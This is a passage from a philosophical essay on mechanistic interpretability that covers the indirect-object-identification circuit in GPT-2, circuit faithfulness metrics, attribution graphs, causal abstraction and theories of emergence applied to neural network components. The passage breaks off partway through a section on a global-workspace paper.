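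### The circuit for indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) carried out the best-known study of this kind, using the smallest version of GPT-2. They gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". One way to find the right word is to list all the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that is left. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the task as a benchmark, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) does.

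Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance using its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of the sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

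Starting from the output and working backwards, the researchers looked for heads that affected this difference. They used path patching, which replaces what one head sends along one route with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
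| Induction | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | Attend to names but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | Take over when researchers remove the name movers |

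Tests other than removing heads also support these roles. Wang and colleagues calculated what a name mover would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also separated two signals that the S-inhibition heads might carry, the repeated name itself and its position. When they patched in outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with the positions changed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names and kept the positions, it fell by less than 8% as much. The earlier heads therefore mainly pass on the position of the repeated name rather than its identity.

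Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating the correct name should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these inputs without the circuit. Kästner and Crook describe a similar case in CLIP, an image model that mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck the word "phone" on it. Researchers could explain the mistake once they had found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

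### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, and let $F(C)$ be the same average after ablating every head outside the circuit $C$. They ablated a head by replacing its activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information that all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

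A circuit $C$ is faithful to a model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ measures performance on the task. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports a gap of 0.46 for its circuit in GPT-2 small, which achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

Faithfulness alone is not enough. If a model runs two separate circuits side by side and either can do the job, each is faithful without the other. The second criterion, completeness, therefore requires that the circuit and the model stay similar when researchers damage both. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit,

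$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that researchers have also ablated $K$. Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so nobody could test them all. The circuit did well on random sets and on whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for damaging sets one component at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. They could not usually make sense of these sets, which mixed heads from different classes.

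A minimal circuit contains no unnecessary components. For each component, there should be some set $K$ of other components such that removing both the component and $K$ gives a clearly different result from removing $K$ alone. Every component passed this test, but some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its gap was 0.1, slightly more faithful than the full circuit. It did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. A component realist can take the full circuit as a discovery about some of the network's parts, but the results give much less support to the claim that these 26 heads, and no others, do the task. They also left out the MLPs, apart from finding that the model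 can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

### What the ablation method decides

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in other ways. Researchers can ablate whole heads or only particular connections between them. They can replace an activation with an average or with its value on one other sentence, either at every word or only at selected ones. The paper compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two used the same combination of methods.

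Ablating connections instead of heads gave much higher scores, while using values from single sentences gave lower scores than using averages. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis was about particular connections at particular words. The version of the test that best matches it gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model does.

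A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives a score of 2 divided by 2.25, or 89%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, for an average of 137.5%. On the real task, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but differs greatly from it on many individual sentences.

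Miller and colleagues argue that there is no correct circuit to find until someone chooses an ablation method. They examined a very small transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information the model needs about position. If researchers replace the signal on that connection with its value on another text, the output doesn't change, because the positions are the same in every text. But if they replace it with zeros, the model breaks, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under that method.

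A component realist can accept this, because the connection exists in either case. The methods differ over whether keeping track of position is part of the task, much as mechanics might differ over whether the fuel tank is part of what makes a car accelerate. But the boundary of a circuit then depends partly on which question people chose to ask, as someone who holds the label view would expect.

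### Attribution graphs

The heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are components of the architecture, and each may do many unrelated things on other texts. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead built circuits out of features, using a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder uses a few active latents to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

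Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. For their 18-layer test model, the best replacement's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of test texts. They chose texts on which the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so easy cases did not inflate the score.

Agreement on half of the texts is not enough to explain one particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each text they study. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and fix each head's attention at its values in the original model. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This agreement is not evidence by itself, because adding back the errors would guarantee the same output even if the transcoder were useless.

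An attribution graph shows how the local model reaches its answer. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection between them. The links into a latent add up to the total that determines whether it becomes active. The full graph can have millions of links, so the researchers prune it. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounts for. They then group similar latents by hand into larger boxes.

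For the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. The researchers tested this on the original model. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still 9, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. But when they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, whereas using the 6 twice would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues sensibly warn readers not to read too much into such patterns.

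The researchers report that interventions generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. However, the tests were limited. The researchers kept attention fixed at its original values, so an intervention could not change where the heads attend. They also did not recompute the MLPs within the range of layers they were changing. An intervention's effect can therefore match the graph in these tests but differ when the whole network is recomputed.

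Only about 25% of texts give graphs that lead to satisfying insight, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs partially reveal the steps a model took. Some of the gaps come from attention, because the original graphs show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this.

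### Whether the nodes belong to the network

The graph's nodes are parts of the replacement model, not the original network. A cross-layer latent can write to a dozen layers at once, which no neuron in the original does, so one node may represent computation that the original spreads over many steps. The error nodes have no incoming links, so the graph does not show what produces them. Ameisen and colleagues say that the local replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original even though their outputs match.

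A similar doubt applies to the connections between latents, because two latents can have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference and reduce it by taking account of which latents are active together. The connections that count as important across many texts then depend partly on which texts are used.

On the other side, some structure in the graphs has good reason to be in the network as well. One might expect a latent that is active whenever two digits add up to 5, but a single step can't produce it. Let $f(x, y)$ be the total input to a latent when the digits are $x$ and $y$. Because this total is a sum of separate contributions from each digit,

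$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If the latent is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its input is above the threshold in both cases. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same total, so at least one of them must be above the threshold too, and the latent would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The graphs contain intermediate latents for particular combinations of digits, which avoid this problem. The neurons in the original MLPs face the same restriction, so the network probably needs such a step too.

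A node in a graph could therefore describe a real pattern in the network without being one of its components. The interventions support this reading, because the researchers used the replacement model to choose a direction and the original model responded much as they had predicted.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when the nodes are the network's own neurons, more than one circuit may fit. Take a network that decides whether two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, are different. It has four hidden neurons:

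$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(b-a)$$

It computes $y = \tfrac{1}{2}h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$ and outputs "different" if $y$ is more than a quarter. $y$ is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same.

Choosing which of the four neurons to set to zero gives 16 possible circuits. Six of these are perfectly faithful, meaning they still give the right answer every time. The two smallest use different algorithms. The pair $h_1$ and $h_2$ counts the inputs that are on and subtracts if there are two, while the pair $h_3$ and $h_4$ checks for each input whether it is on alone.

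The completeness criterion helps by rejecting both small circuits and requiring all four neurons, but it doesn't determine how to interpret them. One person might say that $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on, since its values are 0, 1 and 2. Another might say that it signals "at least one input is on", and that $h_2$ signals "both are on". Within the circuit of these two neurons, both interpretations predict the same answer for every combination of values the neurons can have, so swapping values can't distinguish them unless someone looks at $y$ itself.

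Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, made a systematic search of this kind. They trained small networks on logical functions and listed all the candidate explanations. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit it in different places. They suggest that this may not matter to people who only want to predict and control a network. Component realists, however, need either stricter criteria or an argument that the surviving explanations are partial descriptions of one mechanism. The second option is easy for the four-neuron network, because it does contain both small circuits.

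### Causal abstraction and the price of a map

Causal abstraction defines more exactly what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such that intervening on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm. In the name task, one variable might be the position of the repeated name. Researchers run the network on two sentences and swap the activations that supposedly hold this variable. They then check whether the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the same swap. The share of swaps for which the answers match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

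Researchers usually allow only simple maps, such as one that reads a few directions, though the definition doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if maps can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions they can match any network with any algorithm. They also trained powerful maps for language models with random weights, which can't do the name task at all, and obtained perfect accuracy on it.

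Roughly, this can happen when every sentence produces a different activation in a layer. A powerful enough map can then identify the sentence from its activation, run the algorithm itself, and produce an activation that makes the network output the desired name. The network supplies little more than a distinct label for each sentence. This is the same trick as finding the prime numbers in a row of zeros, and Millhouse's penalty for long translations is meant to counter it.

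Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend causal abstraction as an account of what it takes to carry out a computation, and tie its value to generalisation and prediction. A defender can reply to Sutter and colleagues that maps must be restricted in advance or penalised for complexity. Testing on new sentences would expose a map that had only memorised the old ones, but not a map that had learned to do the task itself, since that would work on new sentences too.

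A direction with 768 numbers at 8 bits each takes 6,144 bits to write down. If it correctly predicts the results of 100,000 swaps, each with two equally likely results, it replaces a list of 100,000 bits. A map with a million weights takes 8 million bits, so it would have to predict more than 8 million swaps correctly to be shorter than the list. For a random network, the algorithm alone would be a shorter description of how to pick the right name, so the network contributes nothing to the explanation.

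Penalizing complex maps ranks explanations, but people still have to choose how large the penalty should be. Allowing only straight directions would rule out the absurd maps, but it would also miss a variable that a network stores along a curve. A pattern realist can accept a ranking, but someone who wants to know which variables are truly in the network also has to argue that simple maps are more likely to find them.

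### Dormant pathways

Simple maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching a single direction can work for the wrong reason. A network with one input $x$ and three neurons illustrates this. The first and third neurons copy the input, and the second is always 0, so the layer holds $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals $x$. The first neuron has no effect on the output.

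Suppose the input is 1, so the layer holds $(1, 0, 1)$, and a researcher patches the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ with its value from a run on input 5. The first run extends along this direction by half of $(1,1,0)$ and the other run by two and a half times it. The patch therefore adds $2 \times (1,1,0)$:

$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is now $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. But the third neuron, which normally determines the output by itself, has not changed, so the researcher only appears to have found the direction that stores the input. The patch took the difference between the inputs from a neuron that has no effect on the output and wrote it to a neuron that is never active in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this second route dormant. They found examples in the name task and in a task about recalling facts.

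Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this in a published reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that nearly everyone would accept. They attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Makelov and colleagues had not rejected the method altogether, and had included a successful case in which they used the known circuit for the name task to decide where to look.

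Whoever is right about the real examples, the three-neuron network shows that controlling a network through a direction doesn't prove that the network normally uses that direction. Hacking's electrons existed before anyone sprayed them, but patching a direction may create a cause that plays no part when the network runs undisturbed. This is a particular worry when researchers steer with values that ordinary text never produces, as they did to make Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. To support component realism, researchers must also show that the network's own activity varies along the direction and that later layers respond to this variation.

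### Circuits trained to be separable

Another approach is to train networks whose circuits are easy to find. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced nearly all the weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance on a given task.

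One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the text. The model can still do the task when everything outside this circuit is removed, but it fails if only the circuit is removed.

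These nodes are the network's own neurons, and a reader can follow each connection, so they cannot be artifacts of a replacement model. This is about as good a case for component realism as anyone has produced. But the training rewarded separability, so the result does not show that ordinary networks contain similarly separable circuits. At a given size, making the weights sparser also makes the models less capable, so ordinary networks may use their many connections to do something that a sparse network cannot.

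Proponents of superposition can answer that ordinary networks contain the same circuits, but overlapping. That hypothesis needs evidence from ordinary networks. Gao and colleagues reported early attempts to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that researchers could use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one. The sparse model then becomes a kind of replacement model, and researchers must again use interventions to check that the ordinary network works in the same way.

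### Explanations that a network might contain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is something definite for researchers to find. They claim that a network which generalises to new data must have learned some structure, and that its internal steps amount to an implicit explanation of its answers. They call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation", and hold that it is unique and that researchers extract it rather than invent it.

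On this view, the faithfulness that Wang and colleagues measured is behavioural, because it compares only outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanatory faithfulness, which depends on how closely the intermediate activations an explanation gives at each layer match the network's own.

This definition is too weak. Error terms make the local replacement model in an attribution graph match every activation exactly on the text it was built for, but the model may not share the network's mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that an explanation's causal structure should match the network's at each stage, which is closer to what they need. Testing for this match requires interventions, and the results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that more than one explanation can pass such a test.

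Uniqueness is also hard to reconcile with their view that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on how much precision they need. An SAE, for example, builds in the assumptions that features are sparse and lie along directions. The only full account that component realists, pattern realists and defenders of the label view all accept is the list of weights and the arithmetic done with them. It would therefore not settle the dispute to say that the network contains one full explanation and that people extract different simplified versions of it.

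Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that people can understand everything important in how such systems behave, a claim they call Explanatory Optimism. They offer no argument for it and ask others to prove or refute it. If it is false, networks rely on what they call alien concepts, which affect the output but are beyond human understanding. A component realist can allow for this, since a part can function whether or not anyone understands it. In that case, researchers who keep only the features and circuits they can label would miss some of the real ones.

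## Whether a stable whole is more than a label for interactions

A defender of the label view can accept every result from ablation, patching and steering, and explain them all by the weights and the changed activations. If this is a complete explanation, saying that a circuit caused a result is only shorthand for that explanation.

### The causal argument against wholes

The philosopher Trenton Merricks argued along these lines in *Objects and Persons* (2001), using the example of a baseball and a broken window. The ball's atoms, acting together, break the window. The baseball is not one of those atoms, and it doesn't add to their effect or make them move as they do. So unless the window's breaking has two separate causes, each sufficient on its own, the baseball does not break it. Merricks thinks a material object must have causal powers to exist, so he concludes that there are no baseballs.

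Jaegwon Kim had used similar reasoning about the mind, most fully in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). If a state of the brain is enough to make an arm go up, then a mental state that depends on the brain state without being identical to it has nothing left to do. Philosophers call this the exclusion argument. Applied to a circuit, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The members of the circuit, with their weights and activations, cause everything that researchers credit to the circuit.
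2. The circuit, if it exists, is something in addition to its members.
3. Effects do not regularly have two separate and sufficient causes.
4. Something with no effects of its own is only a name.

It follows that the circuit is only a name. Two stones can hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, but it would be a strange coincidence if two sufficient causes coincided every time a network completed a sentence. In one respect, the argument is stronger for networks than for baseballs. Merricks has to trust physics about the atoms, whereas anyone with the weights and the input can calculate the output and check that nothing else was necessary.

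The problem is that this argument applies to more than circuits. A computer stores each activation as a row of bits, and the bits are electric charges in a chip. The charges cause everything that people credit to the activation, so the same four premises imply that activations and weights are only names too. Wallace raised the same difficulty about fluids and molecules, and anyone who accepts that weights are real but doubts that features are still has to answer it.

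Kim did not intend the exclusion argument to rule out ordinary objects such as baseballs. He pointed out that a ten-kilogram table has an effect on a scale that none of its parts has, and he thought exclusion was a problem for two properties of the same thing, such as a person's mental and neural properties. On this reading, the argument is not a problem for circuits, since 26 heads together can do what no single head does. It is still a problem for features if a feature is a property of a layer's state, because the exact activation vector is another property of the same layer and is already sufficient for whatever happens next.

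### What the replies deny

A weakly emergent circuit is not something in addition to its members. In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, Carroll and Parola (2024) call emergence weak when the lower level completely determines what happens at the higher level. Following Mark Bedau, they say one could find the higher-level behaviour by simulating the lower level on a computer. Strong emergence would require something more at the higher level, which a neural network cannot have because its arithmetic already fixes the output. If circuits emerge weakly, a circuit produces an output in the way that a football team wins a match, with no separate event beyond what the members do.

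This saves circuits from the argument but gives their defenders very little support. A random set of heads also causes whatever its members cause together. And someone who holds the label view can agree that a circuit is nothing more than the interactions of its members, because that is what they already believe.

Some philosophers deny that the two causes compete, appealing to multiple realisation, the fact that different arrangements of parts can produce the same higher-level state. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, and so was its being red, which is no coincidence because scarlet is a shade of red. Its being red is also the better explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too.

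Kim answered the argument from multiple realisation with the example of jade, which turns out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. He thought that studying samples of one does not justify conclusions about the other. A network might store "this name occurred before" in ten unrelated ways. If later layers treat each one differently, the phrase may be as unhelpful as "jade", but if they respond to all ten in the same way, it is more like "red".

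Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability bears on whether a whole with no effects of its own is only a name. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he described systems whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example is a building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in a room halves every minute, while the difference between two rooms shrinks by 1% a minute. After ten minutes, the difference between the cubicles is about a thousandth of what it was at the start, while the difference between the rooms is still about 90% of what it was. Predicting the next hour then requires only one temperature per room. The walls make each room a unit regardless of what anyone calls it, even though all the heat moves between neighbouring bits of air.

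Transformers have no obvious walls of this kind, since every head can read what all earlier heads wrote. Carroll and Parola suggest looking for a division into subsystems where each subsystem's state would determine what it did next if the interactions between them were switched off. A planet meets this test because its position and velocity determine its path when nothing else is near, but the set of all the planets' positions does not, because positions without velocities don't determine where the planets go next.

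By this standard, the best subsystems in a transformer may be the separate computations at each token, rather than features or circuits. Only attention moves information between tokens, so without it the MLPs would process each token's vector independently. A circuit whose heads work at several tokens spans several of these subsystems. It could still be more than a label, but the architecture doesn't set its boundary, so its defenders have to find that boundary in what the trained weights do.

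### A test by prediction

Simon's rooms suggest a test. A whole is more than a label if, once someone knows its state, the details of its members add nothing to their predictions. If $M$ is the state of the whole, $X$ is the full list of its members' states and $Y$ is what happens next, the requirement is

$$P(Y \mid M, X) = P(Y \mid M)$$

Suppose three attention heads, A, B and C, are each on or off, independently and with equal chances. This gives eight equally likely patterns. Let the state of the group be its majority, which is on if at least two heads are on. What the majority is worth depends on what the next layer does with the heads:

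| What turns the next layer's output on | Correct predictions from the majority | Correct predictions from head A |
|---|---|---|
| At least two heads are on | 100% | 75% |
| Head A is on | 75% | 100% |
| Head A is on, or both B and C are | 87.5% | 87.5% |

If the next layer reads the majority, the group passes the test. Four patterns count as "on", and knowing which of them occurred doesn't improve a prediction. If the next layer reads only head A, predictions based on the majority are wrong for two patterns, the one where only A is on and the one where only A is off. They are still right three times out of four, but only because the majority correlates with head A. If the next layer gives A more weight than the other heads, predictions based on the majority come close, and the test gives a degree of success instead of a yes or no.

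This answers the exclusion argument because the majority explains something that the exact pattern does not. If A is on and B is off, switching both leaves the output unchanged, as long as the next layer reads the majority. The explanation "the output came on because A and C were on" is true, but it includes a detail that made no difference.

The requirement needs two restrictions. First, the state of the whole must be much smaller than the complete list of its members' states, because that list leaves nothing out and so always passes. Second, the state must predict more than the one thing used to define it. Otherwise, anyone could guarantee a pass by defining a group's state as "whatever makes the model output *sat*".

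Researchers also can't tell by observation alone whether the next layer reads the majority or head A if the three heads agree on all ordinary text, because both then predict equally well. To find out, they have to patch head A alone. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, is a similar method. Researchers replace activations with others that should be equivalent if their account of the network is right, and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

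### Two formal accounts of emergence

Carroll and Parola build a similar idea into a general definition. Let $a$ be a detailed state, let $\Phi$ be the rule that turns a detailed state into a coarse one, and let $E_{\text{micro}}$ and $E_{\text{macro}}$ be the laws that carry each kind of state forward. The coarse description emerges if

$$\Phi(E_{\text{micro}}(a)) = E_{\text{macro}}(\Phi(a))$$

This means that calculating first and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then calculating. Suppose three heads in a later layer each copy the majority of three earlier heads, A, B and C. The later majority then always equals the earlier one, which is a law about majorities alone. Suppose instead that all three later heads copy A. The later majority is on if only A and B were on, but off if only B and C were on, even though the earlier majority was on in both cases. No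 law can therefore predict the later majority from the earlier one alone.

Carroll and Parola stress that throwing away information about a system usually ruins prediction, so it is a special fact about the system if a description that omits information still predicts well. They think such descriptions deserve to count as real in Dennett's sense, even if their predictions are approximate and hold only under certain conditions.

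Carroll and Parola also distinguish local from nonlocal emergence. In local emergence, each small part contributes to only one larger part, as each molecule in a fluid belongs to one small volume at a time. In nonlocal emergence, the larger things depend on many scattered parts. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each neuron contributes to many features, so features could only emerge nonlocally, like Carroll and Parola's examples of mental states and treaties between countries. The same is true of circuits that share heads, because each shared head contributes to more than one circuit.

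Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) give a different account of emergence in *Greater than the parts*. They call a feature of the whole emergent of order $k$ if it carries information about the future that no set of $k$ or fewer parts carries.

The three heads pass at order 1 if the next layer reads their majority, which supplies all of the one-bit output. A single head predicts the output 75% of the time, which removes only 0.19 bits of uncertainty. Even with no overlap between them, the three heads taken separately would supply 0.57 bits, so at least 0.43 bits are available only from considering several heads together. If the next layer reads head A instead, the majority adds no information about the output beyond what A provides.

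The two accounts disagree about three heads that always do the same thing. The majority predicts everything that any of them does, so the group passes the prediction test. But one head predicts just as well as the majority, so nothing emerges in the sense that Mediano and colleagues define. A group of heads that passed both tests would be a much better candidate for a real unit than one that passed only one, because people could ignore its members but would still need the whole.

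Mediano and colleagues accept that their results depend on how people divide the system into parts. Suppose a layer turns on when exactly one of two heads in the previous layer, A and B, is on. Neither head alone gives any information about the output, so the output depends on the pair. But if someone instead describes the same pair by whether A is on and whether the heads differ, the second of these parts predicts the output perfectly. Mediano and colleagues think the results should change in this way, since a theory about wholes and parts ought to depend on what the parts are.

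That is reasonable for neurons and heads, which have a fixed identity, but awkward for the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The prediction test has an advantage here because it compares the state of the whole with all the information about the members, and that total is the same however people divide it.

Both accounts also address downward causation, the idea that a whole acts on its parts. If a later head copies the majority of three earlier ones, the majority predicts that head better than any single earlier head does, and Mediano and colleagues call this downward causation. Carroll and Parola would not, because the lower level in their weakly emergent cases is complete in itself, so any influence from above is only apparent. For a neural network, the difference is mostly one of wording, because Mediano and colleagues are talking about predictive power. They say their measures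 support causal claims only if the probabilities come from interventions or no relevant variable is missing.

### Interactions presuppose parts

An interaction is always between parts, and *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (Jansma, 2025) shows exactly how its size depends on what those parts are. The label view, which holds that a circuit is only a name for interactions, therefore makes interactions sound more fundamental than they are.

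Suppose researchers ablate two heads, A and B, and then restore one or both. Restoring A raises the model's score by 2, restoring B raises it by 1, restoring both raises it by 5, and restoring neither leaves it at 0. Jansma assumes that the total for any set is the sum of contributions from everything that counts as part of it. A theorem called Möbius inversion then recovers the contributions from the totals. If every subset of the heads counts as a part, the contribution of the pair, over and above its members, is

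$$q(A,B) = Q(A,B) - Q(A) - Q(B) + Q(\varnothing) = 5 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 2$$

Here $Q$ is the score and $q$ is the contribution. Suppose someone thinks that B works only on what A provides, so B alone is not a meaningful part. The parts then form a chain from nothing to A to both heads, and the last step contributes 5 − 2 = 3. If the chain starts with B instead, the last step contributes 4. If A and B count as a single component, that component contributes 5 and there is no interaction between them.

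The arithmetic gives one answer for each choice of parts, but it does not determine which parts to use. Jansma says there are no universal criteria for a good decomposition, and the resulting interactions "are not guaranteed to be 'real' or useful".

The result also depends on what people measure. If the scores are differences between the logits of the correct name and the other name, the probabilities of the correct name, considering only those two names, are 50% with neither head, 88.1% with A, 73.1% with B and 99.3% with both. The same formula gives 0.993 − 0.881 − 0.731 + 0.5, or about −0.12. The heads' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects in logits but smaller in probabilities, because a probability cannot rise above 100%.

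Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, looked for interactions between latents in one layer of a small language model. He trained an extra component to predict what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) missed, partly from weighted sums of its latents and partly from products of pairs. Sums made up 95.5% of the correction and products 4.5%. He also changed one unit of this component and found a statistically significant interaction between formality and emotion in the model's choice of words. The evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.027 in a single model. Claflin concludes that networks store both features and how they combine. But whether something counts as a feature or a combination depends on which latents the SAE has. If the SAE had a latent for red cubes, what had been an interaction between "red" and "cube" would be a feature.

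A defender of the label view can reply that neurons and weights are the parts, since engineers built the network out of them. That works for an MLP but not for the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary. The defender could also give up the word "interaction" and say that there is only the function the network computes, which is the same however the network is divided. This is consistent but less informative than the label view first seemed, because the defender can no longer say what the features are names for.

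### Backup heads

Interactions can also be negative. Suppose two heads can each do a job alone and do it no better together. If each restores 3 and the pair also restores 3, the formula gives 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3. A researcher who ablated the heads one at a time would see no loss and might conclude that neither matters.

Something like this happens in the circuit that identifies indirect objects. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the model's logit difference fell by only about 5%, because the backup name movers raised the correct name's logit instead.

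McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that this happens in more than one task. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), they ablated attention layers of a seven-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts, and later layers often made up for part of the loss. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would teach it to cope with damage. Ablating one layer also typically affected only a few later ones, which suggests that a transformer may be closer to Simon's building than its wiring implies.

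Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They found that later components compensated throughout, but incompletely and erratically. These components restored very little on some texts and overcompensated on others.

Component and pattern realists can both use these results. An organisation that keeps working while its staff change is a standard example of a whole with its own identity. Similarly, the function here stays roughly the same while different heads carry it out, which is multiple realisation inside a single network. The results also suggest that researchers should identify the circuit by what it does rather than by a list of heads.

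A defender of the label view will say that no component took over from another. The backup heads apply the same weights as before to inputs that the ablation has changed. In some cases no component even has to respond, because a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size before calculating its logits. Suppose that vector extends 3 units in the direction of the correct name, 2 of them from one head, and 4 units in an unrelated direction at right angles. Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives the name a score of 0.6. Without the head, the vector extends only 1 unit towards the name and its length falls to about 4.12, so the score is 0.24. Dividing by the original length of 5 would have given 0.2. The rescaling has recovered about a tenth of the 0.4 that would have been lost, and nobody would call it a backup. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling accounts for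 part of the compensation in real models.

The results alone do not favour either side. They would support realism about the function if later layers depended only on its outcome, regardless of which heads produced it. But because compensation is incomplete, the output still depends somewhat on which heads are used, so the function passes the prediction test only approximately, and better on some texts than on others.

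### A workspace without its own neurons

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026 (Gurnee et al.), reports a whole that has no members in the ordinary sense. Its main idea comes from a neuroscience theory in which specialised processes do most of the brain's work, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared "workspace" that many processes can read. The paper argues that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has something that functions similarly, and takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

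To find it, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

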